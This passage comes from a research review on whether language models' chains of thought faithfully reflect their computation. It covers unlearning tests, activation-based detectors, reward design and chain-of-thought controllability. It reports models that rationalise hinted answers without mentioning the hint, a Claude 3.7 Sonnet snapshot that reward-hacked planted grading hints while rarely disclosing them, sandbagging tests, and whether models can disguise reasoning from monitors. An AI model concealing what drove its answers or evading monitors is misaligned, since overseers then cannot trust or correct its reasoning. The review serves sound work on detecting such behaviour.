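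The table shows the percentage of chains that pass the hard test, followed by the percentage in which adding a mistake to the text changes the answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
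| Phi-3-mini | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

Unlearning gave the higher figure in 12 of the 16 combinations. Tutek and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an answer can stay the same after unlearning for reasons other than an unfaithful chain. The unlearning may have failed to remove the targeted information, or the model may have had several valid ways to reach the answer.

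The figures could also be too high, because unlearning a step sometimes changes unrelated answers. After the researchers unlearned a step, the model kept 94.8% to 99.5% of its answers to unrelated questions from the same dataset, depending on the model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenbookQA, the figure was 96.1%. If a chain has five steps and these accidental changes are independent, unlearning the steps one at a time would change the answer at least once in $1 - 0.961^5 = 18\%$ of chains, even if none of the steps mattered. That is far below the observed 68.6%, but not negligible.

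A rationalisation could also pass the hard test because its last sentence states the answer, as in "so the answer is the dolphin". Many chains contain such a step, and in the paper's example, unlearning one lowered the answer's probability. The soft score is more useful here because a researcher can leave that step out.

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate how well each step supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the soft scores, so readers are poor judges of which steps rest on knowledge that the model uses. The researchers also had the changed models reason in writing again. When the direct answer and the reasoned answer had both changed in the same way, the new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, as judged by a language model, so the unlearning had affected more than the choice of an answer letter.

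The test covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, because it compares direct answers. It can't assess problems that the model can solve only by writing out the steps, where the written reasoning is most likely to matter. It also suits factual questions better than calculations such as the triangle problem, because arithmetic is harder to unlearn than a fact.

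### Parallel routes and unnatural states

A model can reach the same answer by more than one route, and only some routes use the written reasoning. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, that use the result of the previous written step to produce the next one. On questions that need two facts, models sometimes bypass the text, either by working out the intermediate fact internally or by going straight to the answer through a memorised association. In one study that Pan and colleagues review, performance fell by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed questions that allowed such shortcuts. Jia and Mu cite work by Dutta and colleagues in which a model followed the written steps and a shortcut at the same time, and the two routes converged in later layers.

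This makes negative results hard to interpret. If a researcher disables the route through the text and the answer stays the same, the model may never have used that route, or another may have taken over. Chen and colleagues mention "backup circuits" that compensate for a damaged component. When two routes work, there may be no single correct account of which one produced the answer, and a chain of thought could accurately describe one of them.

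Positive results can also mislead, because an intervention can change the answer for unrelated reasons. Cox and colleagues found that strong steering often left a model unable to produce a readable answer, and that steering with even an unrelated direction changed the answer up to about half the time, as random guessing between two options would. Comparisons with random directions help rule out general damage to the model, but not what Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work, call "interpretability illusions", where changing a feature alters the output through some other part of the network.

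The evidence is also uneven across models. Apart from the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experiments that intervened on activations or parameters used models with at most 9 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions or short word problems. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model studied, has been examined internally only with probes. They can often read the answer early on, but no one has tested at that scale whether changing the early signal would change the answer.

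## Can evidence from a model's internals be turned into a detector?

Probes and attribution graphs can show what tends to happen inside a model, but a detector has to score a single trace. To build one, researchers usually choose something to measure in the activations, measure it on labeled traces, and fit a classifier that turns the measurement into a score. They then set a threshold and test the classifier on new traces. The labels matter as much as the measurement because they determine what the classifier learns to detect.

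*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem to argue for looking inside the model. A behavioural detector uses only a model's responses to chosen interventions, such as added hints or edited steps. If one model uses its written reasoning and another doesn't, but both respond identically to every one of these interventions, the detector must give them the same score. The proof takes a few lines, and the result applies only to the chosen interventions. Further tests or the models' activations might still distinguish the two.

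### Would the model have given this answer without the hint?

When a model gives the hinted answer, it may have followed the hint or reached the same answer anyway. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to tell these cases apart. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with a hint towards each option. They call a response *motivated* if the model switched to the hinted option, *aligned* if it also chose that option without the hint, and *resistant* if it kept a different answer.

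The experiment covered Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four datasets. The hints were an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, and metadata. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers left out any response whose reasoning contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so the remaining text rarely revealed the hint.

Their probe is non-linear. It scores a new activation vector $x$ by its similarity to labelled vectors $x'$:

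$$K_M(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top} M (x-x')}\right)$$

Here $L$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and the matrix $M$ controls how much each direction counts. Over ten rounds of training, $M$ gives more weight to the directions along which the prediction changes most.

At the end of the reasoning, the probes separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano, which was given the prompt, the hint and the whole trace. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma but smaller for Llama. Probes that used only the activations from before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the full text. When these probes also had to rule out resistant responses, their AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.82. A developer could use such a probe to flag a question before the model generates a long chain of thought.

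A second probe predicted which option the hint had pointed to. For Qwen on MMLU, when the hint was an expert's opinion, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and 95% at the end. Accuracy at the end was also high when the model didn't follow the hint, so the probe wasn't simply detecting the answer the model was about to write.

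The main probes may partly detect wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 80% of four-option questions right without a hint and follows right and wrong hints equally often. Its aligned responses are then right 80% of the time. A motivated response is right only if the model's own answer was wrong and the hint pointed to the correct option, which happens about 7% of the time (0.2 × 1/3). A detector that flagged every wrong answer would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.93 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.87. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a conflict between the hint and the model's stored knowledge. Such a probe would still be useful for monitoring, but its score wouldn't show that it detects rationalisation. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't compare their probes with this baseline or establish which features the probes rely on.

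### From incorrect steps to unfaithful ones

Attribution graphs contain much more detail than a single activation vector. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) introduces CRV, a method that uses them to find incorrect reasoning steps. It builds a graph for each step, summarises it with statistics such as the number of active features and how densely they connect, and feeds these to a classifier. The graphs of incorrect steps had a recognisable structure, though it differed between kinds of task. The researchers also corrected some of the model's errors by changing individual features, which is evidence that the graphs capture part of what caused those errors.

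CRV is therefore not a detector of unfaithfulness. It should flag an honest error, such as the 17 cm perimeter, and a valid rationalisation contains no incorrect step for it to find.

Shen, Tan and colleagues, five of whom also worked on FaithCoT-Bench, adapted circuit tracing to unfaithfulness in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Their system, CIE-Scorer, works through the trace one sentence at a time:

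1. *Choose the tokens.* It first drops the tokens that the model was most certain about. It then replaces each remaining token in turn, has the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the sentence's meaning and the model's next predictions change. It keeps the few tokens with the largest effects, giving extra weight to those the model was uncertain about.
2. *Trace a small circuit.* It builds an attribution graph that ends at the last of these tokens and includes only features at the chosen positions.
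3. *Build the internal graph.* A neural network compresses each circuit into a vector. These vectors become the nodes of a graph with one node per sentence. Edges link each sentence to the next and to later sentences with similar vectors.
4. *Build the external graph.* For the written reasoning, it averages the model's activations over each sentence at layer 15 and adapts the result with a second small network. It then connects the sentences by the same rule.
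5. *Measure the discrepancy.* It looks for the matching between the two graphs that makes them most alike. The remaining difference is the unfaithfulness score.

The last step uses the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance. If $A$ and $B$ contain the edge weights of the two graphs, $x_i$ and $z_k$ are their sentence vectors, and $\pi_{ik}$ is the extent to which sentence $i$ in one graph matches sentence $k$ in the other, the distance is

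$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left[\alpha\,(A_{ij}-B_{kl})^2+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x_i-z_k\rVert^2\right]\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

The first term compares how the sentences connect and the second compares their content, with $\alpha$ setting the balance.

CIE-Scorer saves time and memory by tracing only a few tokens per sentence. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half the peak memory. It also took 68% less time on TruthfulQA and 47% less on AQuA. On the other two datasets, CRV ran out of memory on an 80 GB graphics card. Tracing so few tokens may miss some evidence, because a model that has already settled on an answer may be very certain about the tokens that matter.

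The table shows accuracy and then F1, both in percent, for traces from Llama-3.1-8B. For this comparison, the researchers trained CRV's classifier on faithfulness labels instead of correctness labels.

| Dataset | Prompted judge | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 52.9 / 59.4 | Out of memory | 69.0 / 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
| AQuA | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 72.8 |
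| HLE-Bio | 70.2 / 69.2 | Out of memory | 78.0 / 79.7 |

CIE-Scorer scored highest on all four datasets, but its F1 was only 1.4 to 4.2 points above that of the best competing method. These differences are also uncertain because the datasets are small. HLE-Bio, for example, has about 160 traces from four models, so only about 40 come from Llama.

The score is also less direct than the word "discrepancy" suggests. Both graphs, including the one that represents the text, come from the model's activations. The researchers also train the two networks to make the distance small for traces labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means that the trace resembles the unfaithful ones in the training data, which doesn't by itself prove that the text departs from the computation. When the researchers removed the network that compresses the circuits, average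 accuracy fell from 75.5% to 65.5%, so the result depends considerably on this learned part.

### Describing the activations in words

VERITAS, the detector by Wang and colleagues, translates activations into words before it classifies them. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ would affect those at the final layer $L$, for the same token and all later ones:

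$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \geq t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The model normally uses the matrix $W_U$ to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The result is a list of probabilities for the tokens that the activations $h$ make the model more likely to write.

To find useful words, the researchers take questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful trace and divide each trace into fifths. For every layer and fifth, they subtract the average activations of the unfaithful traces from those of the faithful ones. The words that best match this difference become *anchors*. On BonaFide, they included "text", "provided" and "assess". VERITAS then describes a new trace by three sets of features:

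- *Map* records how strongly the activations match the anchors at each layer and stage of the reasoning.
- *Profile* records how strongly they match each anchor overall.
- *Dynamics* records whether the matches keep changing in the same direction from one layer or stage to the next.

A linear classifier combines them. On BonaFide, with Qwen3-4B, the match with the anchors peaked around layers 22 and 23 for faithful traces and near layer 17 for unfaithful ones.

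The next table gives balanced accuracy followed by AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average. It is useful here because 87.5% of the BonaFide traces are unfaithful. The figures for FaithCoT-Bench are averages over its four datasets, calculated from the published results.

| Method | BonaFide, Qwen3-4B | BonaFide, Llama-3.1-8B | FaithCoT-Bench, Qwen3-4B | FaithCoT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B |
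|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (7–8 billion parameters) | 0.58 / – | 0.43 / – | 0.57 / – | 0.52 / – |
| Answer tracing | 0.63 / 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.61 / 0.65 |
| Probe, averaged over tokens | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| Probe, last token | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.65 |
| VERITAS | 0.85 / 0.88 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

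VERITAS has the best balanced accuracy throughout, but an ordinary probe has a higher AUROC with Qwen3-4B on BonaFide. Some of VERITAS's advantage in balanced accuracy may come from the training settings. Wang and colleagues gave the rarer class extra weight when they trained VERITAS but not when they trained the probes, which matters when seven traces in eight are unfaithful. They also reported the VERITAS configuration with the highest balanced accuracy but fixed the probes' layer in advance.

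The judges were weak, and one did worse than guessing on BonaFide. Wang and colleagues didn't test a stronger judge, so the comparison doesn't show that VERITAS detects more than a competent reader would.

The activations mostly don't come from the model that wrote the reasoning. Wang and colleagues feed finished traces from other models into Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and record the activations as these models process the text. For a trace from GPT-4o-mini, VERITAS therefore has no evidence of how GPT-4o-mini reached its answer, and any signal must come from the text. This makes VERITAS easier to use, because it needs only the reading model's weights and, after a one-time calculation of the lens, one pass through that model per trace. But using a different model weakens the claim that VERITAS puts the original model's computation into words.

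CIE-Scorer examines the model that wrote the trace, but it needs that model's weights and a matching *transcoder*, a component that breaks part of each layer into features for circuit tracing. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model, though the company that owns the model could.

### What happens on new data and new models?

Detectors often do worse on data that differ from their training data. Mohammad and colleagues trained six detectors on traces built from 750 questions and tested them on other subjects, models and languages. Their own detector, SIFT, measures how far the activations move between layers and between tokens, how early the activations point to the final answer, and how stable the model's attention is. Training penalises SIFT for relying on patterns that hold in only some of the training conditions. The table shows the detectors' AUROCs.

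| Detector | Familiar data | New subject | New model | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a planted cue | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Responses to edited reasoning | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Probe on the final layer | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Behavioural and internal features combined | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

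The first two detectors, which rely on behaviour alone, did best on familiar data, but their performance fell the most on new subjects. SIFT's performance fell the least overall, partly because it started lowest. On new subjects and new models, SIFT was no better than the best existing detector. In separate tests where it was trained on one model and tested on another, its AUROC averaged only 0.58, compared with 0.76 on the model it was trained on. Training on four models raised its AUROC on new models to 0.65.

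SIFT also gave no verdict on 51% of traces. The researchers found no significant difference between SIFT and a simple ensemble, which averaged the scores of several copies of another detector, when both gave verdicts on 70% of traces. They report an overall score of 0.72 for SIFT, but by their own definition this score can't exceed the share of traces that get a verdict, which was 0.49.

Their main conclusion also conflicts with their results. They attribute over 80% of the detectors' instability to random variation between training runs rather than to changes in the data. Random variation accounts for 82% of the changed verdicts for the attention-based detector, but only 30% for the other four baselines and 27% for SIFT, so changes in the data matter more for most of the detectors. The main text also doesn't explain how they got results for Claude-3 and GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders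 can't read. These problems make the exact figures hard to trust, though other studies also find that detectors perform worse on new data.

CIE-Scorer transferred unevenly between datasets. When trained on TruthfulQA, it reached 90.5% of the F1 on LogiQA that it got when trained on LogiQA itself. When trained on HLE-Bio, it reached 103.6%, but relative to a low baseline F1 of 60.8%. Most transfers to or from AQuA, a dataset of algebra problems, kept less than half of the F1 from training on the target dataset.

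VERITAS kept 88% to 90% of its original balanced accuracy of 0.72 when the researchers applied it to another FaithCoT-Bench dataset without retraining. Guessing would score 0.5, which is 69% of the original, so VERITAS lost about a third of its advantage over chance. When the researchers trained the classifier on Llama's activations and applied it to Qwen3's, it kept 81% to 89% of its balanced accuracy, depending on how coarsely they grouped the layers, but scored only about 0.56 to 0.60. Both models were processing finished traces, so this test doesn't show whether the detector works for a new model's own reasoning.

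### What do the labels allow a detector to learn?

CIE-Scorer is trained on labels from the FaithCoT-Bench annotators, who read only the text. If they label a fluent rationalisation as faithful and the detector flags it, the benchmark counts that as an error, even if internal evidence reveals a mismatch between the text and the model's computation. A high score therefore shows that the activations help predict the annotators' labels.

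The labels for the part of BonaFide that VERITAS uses have a firmer basis. Each question comes with a misleading hint, and the benchmark keeps only traces whose answer follows it. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint and as unfaithful if it doesn't. The hint is a likely cause of the answer, but the two classes still differ in what the text says, so a detector can learn to separate them by recognising whether a trace admits to using the hint.

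Labels from a language model are easier to collect but even less reliable. *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an annotating model the question, the correct answer, the predicted answer and the chain of thought. The prompt defines a step as faithful if it "accurately reflects the model's internal reasoning step", but none of this material shows the internal reasoning. The prompt also allows the label "uncertain", which would often be the only justified one. Including the correct answer could lead the annotating model to treat wrong answers as unfaithful.

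Mirtaheri and Belkin avoid this circularity by comparing the model's answers with and without the hint, so their labels don't depend on how the reasoning reads. But their method requires a known hint, so it can't label a trace in which the model rationalised an unknown bias.

Another option is to take the labels from the model's activations. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations that a model writes after its answer. In one example, the model is asked for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. If its explanation names Ingmar Bergman, the researchers check whether Bergman appears in the activations while the model is answering, using a tool that translates activations into words. If so, they label the explanation faithful. By this test, 69% of Gemma-2-27B's explanations for correct answers were faithful. The researchers then train a linear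 probe on such labels to detect unfaithful explanations directly.

These labels depend on the translation tool instead of a reader's impression, so a probe trained on them will learn the tool's mistakes. Finding Bergman in the activations doesn't prove that the model used him to reach "Sweden", since it might have associated the film directly with the country. For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues alter the activations linked to a concept and measure the effect on the answer, which is closer to a causal label. But a chain of thought contains many dependent steps, and their method tests the concepts in an explanation rather than the order in which the model used them.

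## Does training models to reason better make their reasoning more faithful?

Developers train models to reason mainly to get more correct answers. They can reward correct final answers, correct steps, or steps that pass a formal check. None of these rewards depends on whether the text describes the model's computation, so any gain in faithfulness is a side effect.

### What each reward pays for

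In RLVR, a program compares the final answer with a known solution. If $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the reasoning, $y$ the answer and $R(y)$ the reward, the basic form of the training moves the model's weights in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)\,\big(\nabla \log p(r \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y \mid x, r)\big)\Big]$$

RLVR rewards only the answer, but the first gradient makes any reasoning that preceded a rewarded answer more likely. Reasoning that helps the model find the answer therefore becomes more common, but misleading text that happens to precede right answers can become more common too.

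Process supervision rewards individual reasoning steps. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023), who used human judgements of intermediate steps. The concern was that a model rewarded only for its conclusions can learn to reach right ones through invalid reasoning. To see how common this is, Cao and colleagues formally checked models' solutions. They report that 39.3% of steps failed the check in chains with right answers, and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones.

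These rates may be too high. In the paper's example, Alice scores higher than Bob and Charlie, Diana scores higher than Charlie, and a model concludes that Diana scores higher than Bob. The premises neither prove nor contradict this conclusion, yet the paper calls the failed steps "formally disproved". If the count includes every step that the checker couldn't derive, some of those steps may only have left something unstated. Translation errors could also inflate the count.

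A formal reward uses a solver or proof checker instead of a human judge. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes PRoSFI, in which the model writes its reasoning in prose along with a structured list of steps. Each step contains a conclusion in a formal language, the premises or earlier steps it depends on, and the rule that connects them. A program turns each step into a small problem for a formal verifier, and the reward depends on the results. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) describes PROOF-R1, which trains a model to construct a proof whose intermediate conclusions and dependencies a program can check.

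Suppose the user in the triangle problem has again suggested option B (30 cm), which is correct. The table shows how each kind of reward would treat five possible traces.

| What the model writes | What determined its answer | Reward for the answer | Reward for correct steps | Reward for formally checked steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The third side is 13 cm, and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm, so B | The calculation | Full | Full | Full |
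| The same text | The user's remark | Full | Full | Full |
| The third side is 16 cm, and the perimeter is 30 cm, so B | The user's remark | Full | Lower | Lower |
| The user thinks it's B, so B | The user's remark | Full | Probably lower | Lower |
| The perimeter is 5 + 12 = 17 cm, so A | The calculation | None | Lower | Lower |

A post-hoc rationalisation with valid steps earns the full reward in every column. Rewarding steps discourages careless rationalisations, like the one with the 16 cm side, but it also discourages the honest admission in the fourth row, because "the user thinks it's B" doesn't imply that B is right. A model that follows its users' hints would earn more by inventing a derivation than by admitting what it did. This is a prediction from how the rewards work, not an experimental result. A developer could avoid this problem by telling the grader to accept admissions.

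Rewarding steps also puts training pressure directly on the text that a monitor reads. For this reason, OpenAI tries to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found that it had accidentally graded them for several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it still expects enough pressure to cause one. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would have caused. Small amounts of grading may therefore do little harm, but process supervision applies the pressure throughout training.

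### Disclosure under outcome rewards

Yanda Chen and colleagues, who ran the hint tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 described earlier, also tested whether training with outcome rewards makes a model's reasoning more faithful. According to Anthropic, they had noticed that models seldom used their unfaithful chains of thought to reach an answer. They reasoned that harder tasks would force a model to rely on its written reasoning and so make it more likely to mention a hint.

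"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" describes training an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems, with rewards based only on the outcome. The share of used hints that the model disclosed at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off, and much more training didn't raise it above 28% on MMLU or 20% on GPQA. Since disclosure rose by at least 41% and stayed at or below 28%, it must have started at about 20% or less. The model therefore still left most hints unmentioned, despite the large relative gain.

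One possible reason for the plateau is that the training and test tasks differ. A model may need written reasoning to solve a hard coding problem, but it can answer a multiple-choice question without any, especially when the prompt contains a hint. Learning to reason better on coding problems would then not necessarily make the model disclose more when it answers multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a piece of grading code, and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. Exploiting such hints is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of the prompts, but in more than half of the training environments, it mentioned the hack in less than 2% of its chains of thought.

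The model often made up a justification for the hinted answer instead of mentioning the hint. In Anthropic's example, the model gets a medical question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that points to fish. It argues at length that fish is correct, then picks it without mentioning the hint.

Reinforcement learning may have strengthened an existing habit rather than taught the model to conceal the hack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already left out most hints, and the reward was the same whether it mentioned them or not. Either way, a developer would rarely catch the reward hacking by reading the model's chains of thought, because its behaviour changed almost completely and it rarely wrote down why.

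### When does RLVR make reasoning easier to monitor?

Other researchers have seen monitorability improve early in RLVR without any reward for it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated when this happens. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or mixtures of these. The instruction-following tasks have constraints that a program can check. They rewarded only correct answers and the required format.

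They measured monitorability with a score from the work behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Most of their tests plant a hint to a wrong answer. A second language model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. Let $p_1$ be the share of responses that give the hinted answer when the hint is present, and $p_0$ the share that give it anyway. If the monitor flags a share $f$ of the hinted answers, and correctly leaves alone a share $s_0$ of the responses written without a hint and $s_1$ of those that resisted one, the score is

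$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(\frac{f\,p_1}{p_1 - p_0},\; 1\right)\times\sqrt{s_0\,s_1}$$

For example, suppose a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 20% without it. A third of its hinted answers would have occurred anyway, so the monitor needs to flag only two-thirds of them for the first factor to reach 1. If it flags half, the first factor is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75. With $s_0 = 0.9$ and $s_1 = 0.8$, the score is 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64. Unlike a simple disclosure rate, this measure penalises false alarms. But the monitor is also given the hint, which makes detection much easier than when the influence is unknown.

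The table shows the change in this score, averaged over both models and several kinds of test question.

| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four subjects | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

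Most of the improvement came early, as in the experiment on Claude, but the method exaggerates this pattern. The early gain is the highest score in the first 300 steps minus the starting score, so random variation alone would produce a positive number. Measuring the later gain from that peak makes it look smaller.

The gains depended heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science lowered its scores slightly on science questions and substantially on code and on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Diverse data and instruction-following data generally helped, but instruction-following data alone wasn't best for both models. The smaller model peaked at 0.39 when trained only on instruction following, 0.42 when trained on everything else, and 0.50 when trained on the full mixture.

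Xiong and colleagues also trained models for 600 steps on the other subjects and then 600 steps on instruction following. This produced the highest peaks, 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model. These models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the extra training may explain some of the advantage. For Qwen3-4B, the lead over the full mixture was less than 0.01.

Training on harder problems also led to lower scores. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard ones. After training on the hard set, it scored only 0.06 on mathematics questions alone. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for the reward to establish consistent habits. Allowing longer responses during training also lowered the average score, from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with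 8,192, although the model became slightly more accurate.

This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' idea that hard problems encourage faithful reasoning, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to settle the question. For example, a problem that is hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model may be easy for Claude. The important factor seems to be whether the model succeeds often enough to learn from its successes.

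Accuracy and monitorability didn't reliably improve together. Their correlation was positive or negative depending on the model and subject, so a developer can't assume that a checkpoint with better benchmark results is easier to monitor. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its general performance substantially worse.

### Does better monitorability mean greater faithfulness?

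Xiong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internals. Monitorability usually rose as the models' responses became more predictable, which suggests that the models had settled into a narrower range of reasoning patterns. It also rose as the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and as the answer attended less to the reasoning.

This pattern is a reason to doubt that the score measures faithfulness. The hints are in the prompt, so a model that attends more to the prompt will probably mention them more often, even if its answer depends no more on its reasoning than before. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability" for this reason. They also acknowledge that attention is weak evidence of what a model uses, and their figures average over every layer and attention head.

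In a separate test, they therefore changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, the results rose and fell with the monitorability score on most tasks. For the smaller model, the relationship was less consistent outside mathematics. This makes it less likely that Qwen's gains come only from reading the prompt more closely. But a model that always copies the last line of its reasoning would do well on this test, even if a hint had determined that line.

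The harder test questions also had lower monitorability scores. Experiments that examined models' internals or planted errors found that written reasoning matters more to the answer on harder questions. These results are compatible because a model that can't solve a problem may depend on its written steps to get from a hint to an answer and still not mention the hint.

### Formal checks during training

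In Cao and colleagues' system, the model alternates between ordinary reasoning and code for a formal check. An interpreter runs the code, and the model reads the result before it continues. In the first stage of training, the model imitates worked examples. To make these, the researchers took DeepSeek-R1 solutions that reached the right answer and had another language model split them into parts, write a check for each part and predict the check's output. They kept an example if the real output matched the prediction. If the difference was minor, that language model rewrote the reasoning to fit the real output.

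The second stage is reinforcement learning. The paper describes the method as penalising errors in intermediate steps, but the reward for a properly formatted response is

$$R = R_{\text{struct}} + \begin{cases} W - \lambda\,\Delta_{\text{len}} & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ -W & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

The first term rewards correct use of tags and penalises too many calls to the interpreter. $W$ is a fixed weight, and $\Delta_{\text{len}}$ measures the difference in length between the model's answer and the reference answer. No term depends on whether a step passes its check. A failed check can affect the reward only by changing what the model writes next, and a rationalisation that ends in the right answer receives the full reward. In practice, this is an outcome reward for a model that has access to a verifier.

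It did make the models more accurate. The averages over six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Ordinary reasoning | Reasoning with formal checks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 36.3% | 49.8% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.9% |

Most of the gain came from the imitation stage. Some of it also came from calculation rather than verification, because the interpreter can do arithmetic that the ordinary models had to do in text. An earlier version required a verdict after each part of the solution, and models used the solver to confirm sums instead of calculating them. Mathematics scores improved substantially after the researchers dropped this requirement.

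Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned models using VeriCoT, their checker for finished chains of thought. They trained models to imitate chains that passed the check, and separately used its results to form pairs for preference optimisation. They report gains in validity and accuracy.

Neither team measured faithfulness. Cao and colleagues report accuracy, and a higher pass rate after training on VeriCoT's verdicts shows that a model has learned to write what VeriCoT accepts. The rewritten examples are a particular concern because they teach a model to write reasoning that fits a result it already has. When the trained model runs new code, however, it receives the output before writing the next part of its reasoning, so the output can influence what follows. Researchers could test whether it does by returning a false output and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

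### Can a model control its chain of thought?

Training might affect how easily a model can disguise its reasoning, even if it doesn't make that reasoning more faithful. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities tested this by measuring *controllability*. Their paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, defines this as a model's ability to control its chain of thought in ways that make monitoring harder. The researchers couldn't easily reproduce a real motive to evade a monitor, so they tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason.

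The CoT-Control test suite combines over 13,000 benchmark questions with instructions such as writing the reasoning only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. Current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%, although The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives 36.1% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models followed such instructions much better in their final answers, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. In one case, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noted that it had used it, and then used it four more times.

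Larger models were somewhat more controllable, but longer reasoning reduced controllability. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also appeared to reduce it. The controllability score of a version of OLMo-3-7B fell by more than a factor of ten over the course of reinforcement learning on mathematics.

Part of that fall could come from the scoring, which counts a chain only if all of it complies. If a model has a 98% chance of following the instruction in each sentence, independently of the others, a chain of 20 sentences will comply 67% of the time ($0.98^{20}$), but a chain of 200 sentences will comply less than 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning often makes chains longer, so the score could drop even if the model's control over each sentence stayed the same.

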